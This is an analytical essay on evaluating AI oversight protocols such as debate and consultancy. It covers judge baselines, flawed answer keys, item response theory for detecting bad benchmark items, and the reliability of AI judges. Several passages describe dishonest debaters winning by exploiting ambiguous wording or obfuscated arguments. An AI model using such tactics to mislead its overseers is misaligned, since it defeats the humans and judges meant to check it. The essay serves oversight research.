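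In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of research questions written by the model. Those with the list scored 73% and those without 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants also became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One said they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A judge who knows nothing about surgery may still start with a strong belief that the AI is usually right.

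### Measuring what the judge would have done anyway

Researchers can separate the protocol's effect from the judge's prior knowledge only if they know how the judge would have done without help. They can ask each judge for an answer before and after the protocol, or have a separate group answer without it. *Confirmation bias* includes both comparisons, and they give very different impressions.

From the first answer to the last, the freelancers without the list raised the log-odds they assigned to the right answer by 1.17 on average, which multiplies the odds by 3.2. This before-and-after comparison may overstate the AI's benefit, because 20 minutes of web searching might have produced the same improvement without it. Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who answered the questions using web search and no AI, and this group scored 73%, about the same as the others.

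The ten people are too few to settle the matter. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 64% to 82% for their average. Recchia and colleagues also did not assign them to the group at random. But their scores varied more than those of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Among the 106, the standard deviation was only four to six points, no more than chance would produce if everyone had the same ability. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have pulled both good and bad researchers towards the AI's own score of 75%.

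A separate group shows what time and effort achieve without the protocol, but researchers must assign people randomly and include enough of them to balance out differences in ability. Asking every judge for an answer before the protocol removes much of the difference between judges, but it also gives them a second look at the question and may make them reluctant to abandon their first answer. The two methods work well together if researchers ask everyone for a first answer, then randomly assign some people to the protocol and others to think or search for the same length of time without it. *ChatBench* (2025) uses a related design, comparing answers to the same 396 questions from people alone, AI alone and people using AI. An AI judge with no memory between runs largely avoids the effects of answering the same question twice.

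Once researchers have first answers, they also have to decide how to use them. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate led consultancy by nine points on final scores and by 19 points on the change from the starting score, because the debate group had started ten points lower. A third option is to ask how each protocol would have done with the same starting mix. Across both groups, 46% of people began with the right answer. After a debate, 89% of those who began right stayed right, and 35% of those who began wrong corrected themselves. Weighting these shares by the common mix gives

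0.46 × 89% + 0.54 × 35% ≈ 60%.

The same calculation for consultancy, where the shares were 56% and 41%, gives 48%. The adjusted lead is 12 points, with a rough 95% interval of −1 to 26. This estimate is more precise than the other two because it uses the first answers without assuming, as the change score does, that a ten-point lead at the start would still be ten points at the end.

One answer to a two-choice question is a crude measure of knowledge. Recchia and colleagues had participants set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, which distinguishes a confident right answer from a lucky guess. Several unaided questions on the same subject would also help.

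Adjusting for knowledge matters just as much when the judges are AI models. In Engels and colleagues' (2025) study of debates, stronger judges won more often. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may have won more because they knew more of the answers or read better. Showing that they were better at evaluating arguments would require comparing judges who know equally little about the questions.

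### One ability alone and another with AI

All these adjustments use what a judge can do alone to predict what the judge should do with help. This works less well if using AI is a separate skill. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this with an item response model of 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. The model gives each person two abilities. In simplified form, if b is the difficulty of the problem, the log-odds of a correct answer are

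- θ − b when the person works alone, and
- κ − b when the person works with AI,

where κ (kappa) is the person's ability with AI, including the help the AI gives.

Suppose Ana's ability is θ = 1 alone and κ = 1.5 with AI, and Ben's is θ = 0 alone and κ = 2 with AI. On a problem of difficulty 1, Ana is right 50% of the time alone and 62% with AI. Ben is right 27% of the time alone and 73% with AI. Ben is therefore the better choice for a task done with AI, even though Ana is better at solving problems alone. A model with only one ability per person could not represent this.

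Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23, after accounting for problem difficulty and individual ability. People with low solo ability gained most, though those with high solo ability still did best overall. Theory of mind, the skill of working out what others know and adapting to it, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone.

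Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, compare statistical models by expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts answers that were not used to fit it. The difference in favor of two distinct abilities is 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2, so it is very unlikely to be noise. The two abilities could still be related, and the result does not mean that solo skill is irrelevant.

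People also improved on problems that the AI could not solve alone, and those who improved most on these problems tended to improve most on the others (correlation 0.80). Copying the AI's answer can't easily explain this, and Riedl and Rosas take it as evidence that people and AI achieve something together that neither achieves separately. Another possible explanation is that the AI does better in conversation than when someone simply gives it the question. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, that happened in 20 of the 72 cases where a participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong.

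These data also support the log-odds scale better than the coding debates do. On the hardest problems, people answered incorrectly alone but correctly with AI 31% to 38% of the time, compared with 17% to 19% on the easiest, where they had fewer wrong answers to correct. When Riedl and Weidmann let each person's benefit vary with difficulty on the model's log-odds scale, predictions did not improve. Their analysis had an 80% chance of detecting such variation if it was at least 16% as large as the main effect. In this setting, a constant benefit for each person describes the data well, and much of the variation in percentages comes from the choice of scale.

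Researchers running oversight experiments usually choose weak judges by their solo performance. Bowman and colleagues excluded participants with high unaided scores, and Elasky and colleagues describe their pairings by how many problems each model solves alone, though those counts did not predict which pairings would gain. This is a practical problem because, if solo and assisted ability are only partly related, some judges who are weak alone will be strong with help.

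Selecting judges this way can also make a protocol look especially good for weak judges. Suppose solo ability and ability with AI each have a standard deviation of one logit, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The weaker half by solo ability averages 0.8 logits below the mean alone, but only 0.4 below the mean with AI. It therefore gains 0.4 logits more than the average person, and the stronger half gains 0.4 less. Any two partly related abilities with equal spread would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the protocol's design suits weak judges. The same pattern could account for part of Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people with low solo ability gain most.

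A better approach is to test judges on practice questions both with and without help. The practice should cover every protocol in the comparison, because choosing people who are good at judging debates would favour debate. A single measure of assisted ability may not be enough for every protocol. Riedl and Weidmann studied people who could ask a helpful AI whatever they liked. Theory of mind may matter less to a judge who reads a finished debate, or may matter in a different way when a consultant is arguing for a falsehood. Researchers could check this by having the same people judge under both debate and consultancy and seeing whether those who do well in one also do well in the other.

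Each judge would have to answer far more questions than the four per person in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. Participants' accuracy in that experiment correlated only weakly with tests of numeracy (0.25) and syllogistic reasoning (0.15), but accuracy on four questions is such a noisy measure of ability that even a strong relationship would have looked weak.

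## What do ambiguous and mislabelled questions do to the result?

The calculations so far assume that the answer key is correct and that every question has exactly one right answer. When either assumption fails, a protocol's score can be wrong no matter how many judges and questions the researchers use. The size of the error depends on how the question is flawed.

### Four kinds of troublesome question

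If a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%, the final price is 4% lower than the original, so an answer key that lists "the same" is wrong. Real answer keys contain equally clear errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical question whose keyed answer was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when in fact it rises.

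Now suppose the question says only that the shop adds 20% and later takes 20% off. A reader could take the second 20% as a share of the original price, which would return the price to its starting point. Both answers are defensible, but the answer key can list only one.

A question with one clear answer can also contain ambiguous terms that a debater can exploit. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes physics puzzles that a team at OpenAI had people debate in 2019. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. But "the iceberg" could mean the ice and air together, whose displacement does not change, or only the ice, whose displacement rises without making the tub overflow.

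Other questions are merely hard. One of the team's favourites was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble melts. Most people find this confusing. The level stays the same because the cube pushes aside its own weight in water, and the meltwater fills that space.

Researchers should correct or drop questions that have a wrong answer key or two defensible answers, because a judge's correct verdict can be marked wrong. They should keep hard questions and questions with terms whose meaning can shift. If a dishonest debater wins by switching between meanings of a term, the protocol has failed, and dropping the question would hide that failure.

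Ambiguous questions aren't always obvious in advance. Barnes and colleagues only realised that several promising questions were underspecified when they tried to write the dishonest argument and found it quite reasonable.

### Random errors in the key

Suppose a share e of two-choice keys is wrong, and that the errors fall at random, so the judge finds the true answer equally often on these items and on the rest. Let p be the judge's true accuracy. A verdict matches the key if both are right or both are wrong, so

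measured accuracy = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, the measured difference in accuracy between two protocols is 1 − 2e times the true difference. For example, if 10% of keys are wrong, true accuracies of 80% and 90% are measured as 74% and 82%, so a 10-point gain appears as 8 points. The factor contains 2e rather than e because a wrong key causes right verdicts to be scored as wrong and wrong verdicts to be scored as right.

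The smaller gap is also harder to detect. If each protocol were tested on separate items, researchers would need more than twice as many items to detect it, partly because both measured accuracies are closer to 50%, where sampling error is larger.

The measured difference between protocols shrinks less in other cases. With four options and wrong verdicts spread evenly among the incorrect ones, the factor is 1 − 4e/3, because a wrong verdict matches a wrong key only a third of the time. If a share e of two-choice items has two defensible answers and judges match the key on those items half the time under either protocol, the factor is 1 − e.

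A researcher who knows e can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured difference and its margin of error by the factor. This works only if the errors are random.

### When the better protocol loses

Errors in an answer key are seldom random. Question writers tend to make mistakes on questions that are easy to get wrong, and an unaided judge may make the same mistakes. A good protocol would then correct the judge, but the corrected answer would be scored as wrong. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 two-choice items have a wrong key.

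| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| True answer chosen, key right (900 items) | 765 (85%) | 738 (82%) |
| True answer chosen, key wrong (100 items) | 90 (90%) | 40 (40%) |
| True accuracy | 85.5% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy measured against the key | 77.5% | 79.8% |

The judge reaches the true answer more often with Protocol A on both sets of items, and by 7.7 points overall. When answers are scored against the answer key, Protocol A trails by 2.3 points. If the key's errors had been random but equally frequent, Protocol A would still have been about six points ahead.

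Selecting hard questions increases the share of wrong keys, because scores alone can't distinguish a question with a wrong key from a hard one. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong, and researchers keep only the items that a fairly strong model appears to fail. If the model finds the true answer 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 items it will fail 95 that have a correct key and appear to fail 45 that have a wrong one. Almost a third of the selected items now have a wrong key. If the protocol helps equally on items with correct and wrong keys, the shrinkage factor drops from 0.9 to about 0.36, and a 10-point gain would be measured as less than 4 points.

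Bad questions have lowered the rankings of strong AI models in this way. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, are invalid. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest after the benchmark was revised. Leading models answer nearly all of GSM8K correctly, so a few bad questions can determine their order.

### A benchmark repaired after debates

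Debate may also have looked worse than it was on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks in which a program counts as correct if it passes the task's tests. Elasky and colleagues reported in February 2026 that judges accepted 90% of the failing programs under debate, compared with 30% when they saw no arguments. They traced the difference to faults in the tasks and tests.

One task asked for a series whose length was the number of days in a date range, counting both end dates. There are ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

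To find such faults, Elasky and colleagues had AI models read each task's description, tests and reference solution, along with a debate about the task. The models flagged 646 tasks (57%), some for more than one problem.

| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| The description has two or more reasonable readings | 552 |
| A test crashes or requires something impossible | 358 |
| The tests accept trivial programs | 243 |
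| The description contradicts itself or misstates the input or output | 72 |
| The description gives away the solution | 6 |

Of these 1,231 problems, 927 were serious enough to affect whether a program counted as correct. A second review found 122 more tasks to improve, mostly because their tests were weak. Elasky and colleagues revised 768 tasks, left 368 alone and excluded four whose ambiguity they could not resolve with a small rewrite. The process also found nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly.

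The 57% counts flags raised by models rather than faults confirmed by experts. Elasky and colleagues compared the flagging models with a stronger model on only five transcripts. They also required the benchmark's reference solution to pass every revised test. This requirement protects working tasks but would preserve any mistake in the reference solution.

They argue that faulty tests hurt debate more than consultancy, because only debate rewards a critic for pointing out that a sound program will fail the tests. But a judge who believed that critic would reject the program and so agree with the tests. The 90% figure fits a different explanation, in which debaters correctly convince the judge that a program does what the description asks, but the tests fail it. Rerunning the debates on the repaired tasks would show how much of the gap came from faulty tests. The main comparison by Elasky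 and colleagues uses other coding problems and puzzles instead.

They also decided against using mathematics problems graded only on the final answer. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted a crucial step without checking it, and the final number happened to be right. The answer key was correct, but grading against it gave credit to a verdict that rested on an unchecked argument.

### Debaters who exploit the wording

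The iceberg argument first claims that the iceberg's displacement increases, then that the tub therefore overflows. The dishonest debater can say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice if the opponent attacks the first step, or the ice and the air if the opponent attacks the second. Neither meaning makes both steps true, but showing this took more explanation than the limit of 250 characters per argument allowed. Judges also couldn't penalise every ambiguous statement, because honest debaters made them too.

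Barnes and colleagues responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which step is now disputed, so it must either commit to one meaning, which exposes the false step, or give inconsistent answers that the debater can show to the judge. AI debaters need only a saved copy for this, but human debaters need a substitute, such as a teammate who waits outside the room.

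The team reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no accuracy figures. A follow-up, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), found that dishonest debaters could still win with obfuscated arguments, so removing ambiguity was not enough. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that later human experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, have not used cross-examination, and calls for a replication.

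Carro and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, requiring each debater to argue in line with a general position on the topic. For instance, a debater defending the false account of American policy on supersonic flight had to stay consistent with the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words, leaving the judge nothing to decide. They applied the same rule to consultants.

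The rule keeps the two answers distinct, but it also stops a dishonest debater from changing position during the debate, which is how some of the OpenAI debaters won. The gains that Carro and colleagues found may therefore not hold for debaters who are allowed to change position.

### Signs of a bad item

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so researchers use response patterns to decide which to check first. Stronger respondents are more likely to answer a sound question correctly. Truong and colleagues prove that, under the Rasch model, this means respondents who do well on one question tend to do well on the others. If scores on a question correlate negatively with scores on the rest of the test, the question may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

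When the answer key for a two-choice item is wrong, abler respondents seem to do worse on that item. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of choosing the true answer are a(θ − b), where θ is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The log-odds of choosing the answer that the key wrongly lists are therefore −a(θ − b), which gives the item negative discrimination.

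Ambiguous questions can produce a less regular pattern of answers. For instance, *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) explains that respondents of middling ability may do better than the most able ones. A model in which the chance of a correct answer only rises with ability can't reproduce this pattern, so it fits the item poorly.

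A third sign is an upper limit on accuracy. The four-parameter model adds a limit d to the guessing floor c:

p = c + (d − c) × logistic(a(θ − b)).

Here d is the chance that an extremely able respondent matches the key. A sound but hard item has a high b and a d close to 1, because a respondent who is able enough would get it right. A wrong key pushes d towards 0. If an item has two defensible answers, d may fall in between.

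Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this limit to detect wrong answer keys. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, and fitted each usable item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged an item if fixing d at 0 gave the better fit. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 100 most suspicious items, 98% of those with a clear best answer were mislabelled.

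These figures depend on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models to decide which labels were wrong. If strong models share a mistake, a correct label could be flagged and then confirmed as wrong. Precision fell when fewer models supplied the answers.

| Models answering the questions | Wrong labels among the 100 most suspicious items |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
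| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Truong and colleagues had human reviewers examine the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks, and the reviewers confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. Some were failures of automatic grading, such as a program that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, since similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

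Difficulty alone is a poor guide to which items are bad. Hardy and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen bad item scored as more suspicious than a good one on various statistics. On three AI benchmarks, this happened 67% to 76% of the time with estimated difficulty, 71% to 87% with discrimination, and 86% to 91% with their own measure, which is based on whether success on one item goes with success on the others.

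### What only an expert can settle

None of these statistics can separate a wrong answer key from a question that misleads strong respondents. If weak respondents guess while strong ones reason their way to a tempting wrong answer, accuracy falls as ability rises, just as it would with a wrong key. Land and Bikel acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two cases using the responses alone, so they treat a flag as a reason to review the question, not to change the key.

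The number of flags also depends heavily on the method. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had six models answer each question 20 times and flagged questions on which stronger models did unexpectedly worse than weaker ones. Depending on the models, they flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Land and Bikel flagged only 4% of the items they used from GPQA's Diamond subset. On GSM8K, Hu and colleagues' rate ranged from 4% with one family of models to 28% with a mixed group. Rates like these can't serve as estimates of e in the shrinkage formula.

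*A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) checked by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The other questions it checked were genuinely difficult, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

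These studies all examined respondents working alone, so applying their methods to an oversight experiment goes beyond what they tested. Most oversight experiments have too few judges to screen questions well, but many of their questions come from public benchmarks that dozens of models have already answered. Researchers could use those answers to find questions that may be ambiguous or mislabelled before the experiment starts.

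Using the experiment's own verdicts to screen for faulty items would be risky. If debate led able judges to choose a plausible wrong answer, the item would look mislabelled, and dropping it would remove one of debate's failures from the results. Experts should therefore review flagged items without knowing how each protocol did on them, and any correction should apply to every protocol.

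## How reliable are the judge's verdicts?

Even when the answer key is correct, a single verdict is weak evidence about a judge, because the same judge may decide differently on a second reading of the transcript or after a trivial change to its instructions. "Reliable" can mean that a judge repeats its verdicts (consistency), that different judges reach the same verdicts (agreement) or that the verdicts match the key (correctness). Judges can be consistent and agree with each other but still give incorrect verdicts.

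For example, three judges each answer four versions of the price question twice. Each version has a rise and a cut of the same percentage. J1 and J2 believe that equal percentages cancel. J3 works through the numbers but makes one slip on the second run.

| Judge | Correct, first run | Correct, second run | Verdicts repeated | Agreement with J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | – |
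| J2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| J3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 8 |

J1 and J2 are perfectly consistent and always agree with each other, but they are always wrong. A developer who chose judges by consistency or agreement would drop J3, the only useful one.

Real AI judges can also be stable because they miss changes that should alter their verdicts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to the material that judges assessed, some harmless and some that should have changed the verdict. Judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring the harmless edits scored only 0.319 for responding to the others. An oversight experiment could check for this by planting an error in the decisive step of a sound argument and seeing whether the verdict changes.

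### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A judge's verdicts can vary between runs of the same prompt or between different prompts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges that each choose answer A half the time. One chooses effectively at random on every run. The other always chooses A under half of the possible prompts and B under the rest. Repeating a prompt reveals the first judge's inconsistency, but the second's appears only when the prompt changes.

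To separate random variation between runs from the effect of how the instructions were worded, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 pairs of answers to compare, using 48 wordings of the instructions, both orders of the answers and four runs of each combination. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical runs would disagree from 35% to 0.6%. But the part of the disagreement that came from the wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

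Setting the temperature to zero can cause both changes. If the judge chooses A 60% of the time under one wording of the prompt and 40% under another, it will now choose A every time under the first and B every time under the second, so its verdicts are repeatable but still depend on the wording.

A simple analysis would have missed the increase. With only four runs per combination, the share of A verdicts differs between wordings partly by luck, and this luck looks like sensitivity to wording. For K wordings and R runs in each order, it inflates the estimate on average by

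(K − 1) / (2KR) × (chance that two identical runs disagree).

At the higher temperature, this inflation is 47/384 × 0.354, or about 0.043, which raised the uncorrected estimate from 0.011 to 0.055. At the lower temperature, the uncorrected estimate was also 0.055, but almost none of it was inflation. Feng and colleagues correct for this inflation by comparing separate runs. Oversight researchers have the same problem when they ask whether a protocol helps more on some items than on others, because with only a few verdicts per item, chance will make the protocol's effect seem to vary more than it does.

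### Splitting the variation into its sources

Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed in the 1960s and 1970s, extends this idea to any number of sources of variation. The researcher chooses an object of measurement, which is what the scores are supposed to distinguish. Other sources of variation, such as the judges or the prompts, are called facets. A facet is random if the particular judges or prompts used stand in for a larger set. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, for instance, treats its raters as a sample from an unlimited pool of interchangeable raters.

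For example, several AI judges might score a set of proposed solutions from 0 to 100 for how likely each is to be correct. The solutions are the objects of measurement, and the facets are the judges, prompt wordings and repeated runs.

1. Every judge scores every solution under every wording, at least twice.
2. The researcher breaks each score into parts. If the overall average is 60, one solution averages 15 points above it and one judge averages 5 points below it, we expect that judge to give that solution 70. If the judge's average for the solution is actually 78, the extra 8 points are an item-by-judge interaction. This judge likes this solution better than the others do, even allowing for the judge's general harshness.
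3. The researcher estimates the variance of each part across the whole data set. These variances are the variance components, and estimating them is the generalizability study.
4. In a decision study, the researcher uses the components to predict how reliable a different design would be.

If we only want to rank the solutions, the predicted reliability is

V(item) / [V(item) + V(item × judge)/J + V(item × wording)/W + V(run)/(JWR)],

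where J, W and R are the numbers of judges, wordings and runs. Each source of error shrinks only when the design includes more of that source. Let the components be 100 for items, 40 for item-by-judge, 10 for item-by-wording and 50 for differences between identical runs. These numbers are invented, and the other interactions with items are zero.

| Judges | Wordings | Runs of each | Verdicts per item | Reliability |
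|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.85 |

The last three designs all use ten verdicts per item, but verdicts from five judges with two wordings are much more reliable than ten from one judge with one wording. With one judge and one wording, reliability can't exceed 0.67 however many verdicts are collected, because repetition doesn't reduce the two interactions.

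The formula leaves out a judge's general harshness because it lowers every score equally and does not change the solutions' ranking. Harshness does matter if the developer accepts every solution that scores above 50. If average scores have a variance of 20 across judges and 5 across wordings, the error gains two terms, 20/J and 5/W. Reliability for decisions based on a fixed cutoff, called dependability, is then 0.44 for a single verdict and 0.80 for the design with five judges.

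Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared the reliability of human and AI raters on 120 Chinese-language texts by 30 students. Two trained people and seven AI models scored every text. For a test with two tasks of each type and two raters, the predicted reliability was 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters. The AI models differed less in average harshness than the people did, but their rankings of the students differed more. Averaging over two raters removed only part of that difference in rankings.

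Song and colleagues' results also show how much a reliability figure depends on what it is meant to cover. On the email task, the typical correlation between two AI raters scoring the same task was 0.65. The figure fell to 0.29 when the researchers asked how well one AI score on one email task would reflect a student's performance on such tasks in general. *Beyond classical metrics* explains that reliability is always relative to the conditions a researcher wants to generalize to. Even if judges agree about one set of debates, we can't assume their verdicts would be as dependable on new questions, or on new debates about the same questions. An oversight experiment therefore needs to include transcripts as a further facet.

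The largest source of error also differs between settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed three AI judges' verdicts on 141 safety items. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, item-by-judge interactions for 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Adding judges would therefore help more than adding prompts. But in one comparison by Feng and colleagues, differences between identical runs accounted for 76% of Qwen's disagreement with itself, while the order of the answers was the largest source for Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown for debate and consultancy, so researchers would need a pilot study to decide which source of error to spend their budget on reducing.

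### A coefficient that describes the answers

Generalizability theory can't isolate a source of variation that the experiment never varied. Zhu (2026) showed in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* how easily researchers can overlook this. In the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked whether short science answers contained each of the ten points on a checklist. Zhu built the answers from known sentences, so the correct marks were certain. The analysis covers the 180 answers for which the judge's output was readable.

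The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, is a standard measure of whether the parts of a test hang together. For K checklist points, it is

K / (K − 1) × [1 − (sum of p(1 − p)) / (variance of total scores)],

where p is the share of answers credited with a given point. The coefficient is high when answers that earn one point tend to earn the others too. In this case, about 55% of answers contained any given point, so the sum is about 2.47, and the variance of the correct totals was about 4.67. This gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52.

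KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks. An error-free scorer would therefore get almost the same result, so 0.52 does not show that the judge was mediocre. The formula has no term for the judge, and with only one judge and one prompt, no variation in the data can be attributed to the judge alone. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7% had a KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

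The paper gives similar warnings about two other statistics that need no answer key. The table shows all three, with a pass mark of five out of ten where a statistic uses one.

| Statistic | Judge | Error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Share of pass/fail decisions that match the key | 0.93 | 1.00 |

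The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. Because it runs from 0 to 1, it can be mistaken for the probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a different probability. It treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and estimates how often the result would match the result on the whole list. An examiner may want to know that, but the measure penalises even a perfect scorer because the checklist is short.

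Mistakes can even raise KR-20. This judge's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, and Zhu calculates that errors at the same rate, but scattered at random, would have given an average KR-20 of 0.47. If debate made a judge's mistakes more systematic, KR-20 could rise even if the judge gave no more correct verdicts. Oversight experiments have answer keys, so they can report the two error rates directly. Here, the judge credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked 0.1% of those present.

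Without an answer key, researchers can at least vary the wording of the judge's instructions and measure how much the marks change. Zhu simulated this design but did not run it on a real judge. Three wordings were too few for a precise estimate. In the middle 90% of simulated studies of the same judge, estimated dependability ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

### Seven judges under altered prompts

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, did vary the prompt. They added typing errors or line breaks, or replaced a few words with synonyms, and had seven AI judges rate summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images. To analyse the ratings they used a graded response model, which extends the two-parameter model to scales with several steps. The chance of a rating of at least k is

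logistic(α(θ − β_k)),

where θ is the quality of the thing rated, β_k is the quality needed for an even chance of reaching rating k, and α is the discrimination. The rated answers take the place of exam candidates, and the versions of the prompt take the place of exam questions. Each version has its own α and β values.

Choi and colleagues set two criteria for an acceptable judge. The first is prompt consistency. For each version of the prompt, they measure how much estimated quality varies among answers with the same rating. The standard deviation of this figure across versions should be less than 10% of its mean. Second, the reliability of the quality estimates should exceed 0.7.

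No judge met the criteria for both reliability and prompt consistency on all 20 of the qualities rated. By the published scores, GPT-4o met both on six, Gemini 2.5 Flash on three and Qwen3-30B on none. No judge met both on images, where reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96) but prompt consistency was poor. All seven judges had low reliability (0.34 to 0.53) when rating whether dialogues were understandable.

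Choi and colleagues interpret low reliability as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that reliability, like KR-20, also depends on how much the rated answers differ. If nearly all the dialogues were easy to understand, even an excellent judge would have low reliability. Another of Choi and colleagues' results also suggests that low reliability does not always reflect a lack of capability. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of dialogues, its reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. The model was equally capable in both cases, so much of the difference must have come from the scale.

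The model requires ratings, so it does not apply directly to a judge who only picks a winner. Researchers could use it by asking for a confidence rating with each verdict. They would have to compare protocols on the same items and the same scale, because differences in either could also change the measured reliability. Even then, the result would show only how consistently the judge rates answers when the prompt changes slightly, so a judge with a stable false belief would still count as reliable.

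### Harsh and lenient judges

Human raters also differ in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Fifteen people had rated the summaries of 639 articles from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a severity. In this model, the log-odds of one rating over the rating just below it are

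quality of the summary − strictness of the criterion − severity of the rater − a threshold for that step.

The thresholds differ between raters too, so the model can also detect people who avoid the ends of the scale.

T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. The raters who had scored one of these two models were unusually harsh. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept, and the new ranking needs confirming. They fitted the statistical model separately for each source of summaries because they could not estimate a version covering all the sources at once, so the corrected scores may not share a common scale.

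The correction also requires overlap in what different judges evaluate. If one group of people judged only debates and another judged only consultancies, on different items, no statistical model could separate the effects of judge harshness, item difficulty and protocol.

Harshness can also make judges look more erratic than they are. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes regression models for automated graders, with terms for the grader, the item, the AI system that wrote the answer and their interactions. In one simulated example, the human graders were consistently more generous, and a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which suggests that the graders contradicted one another. But the interactions between graders and items were close to zero, and agreement rose substantially once the analysis removed each grader's average severity. *LLM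 judges on trial*, the AI Security Institute's short introduction to this framework, points out that it evaluates the graders and answers the main research question in the same analysis. For an oversight experiment, researchers could replace the term for the AI system with one for the protocol and add an interaction between judge and protocol.

### Sharing the work among several judges

Researchers can also deal with severity when they assign the judges. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models rate one another's answers, and their own, on two benchmarks. With n questions, m answers to each and K judges drawn from a panel of T, the variance of a model's average score is

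V(question)/n + V(answer)/(nm) + V(residual)/(nmK) + [V(judge)/K] × (T − K)/(T − 1).

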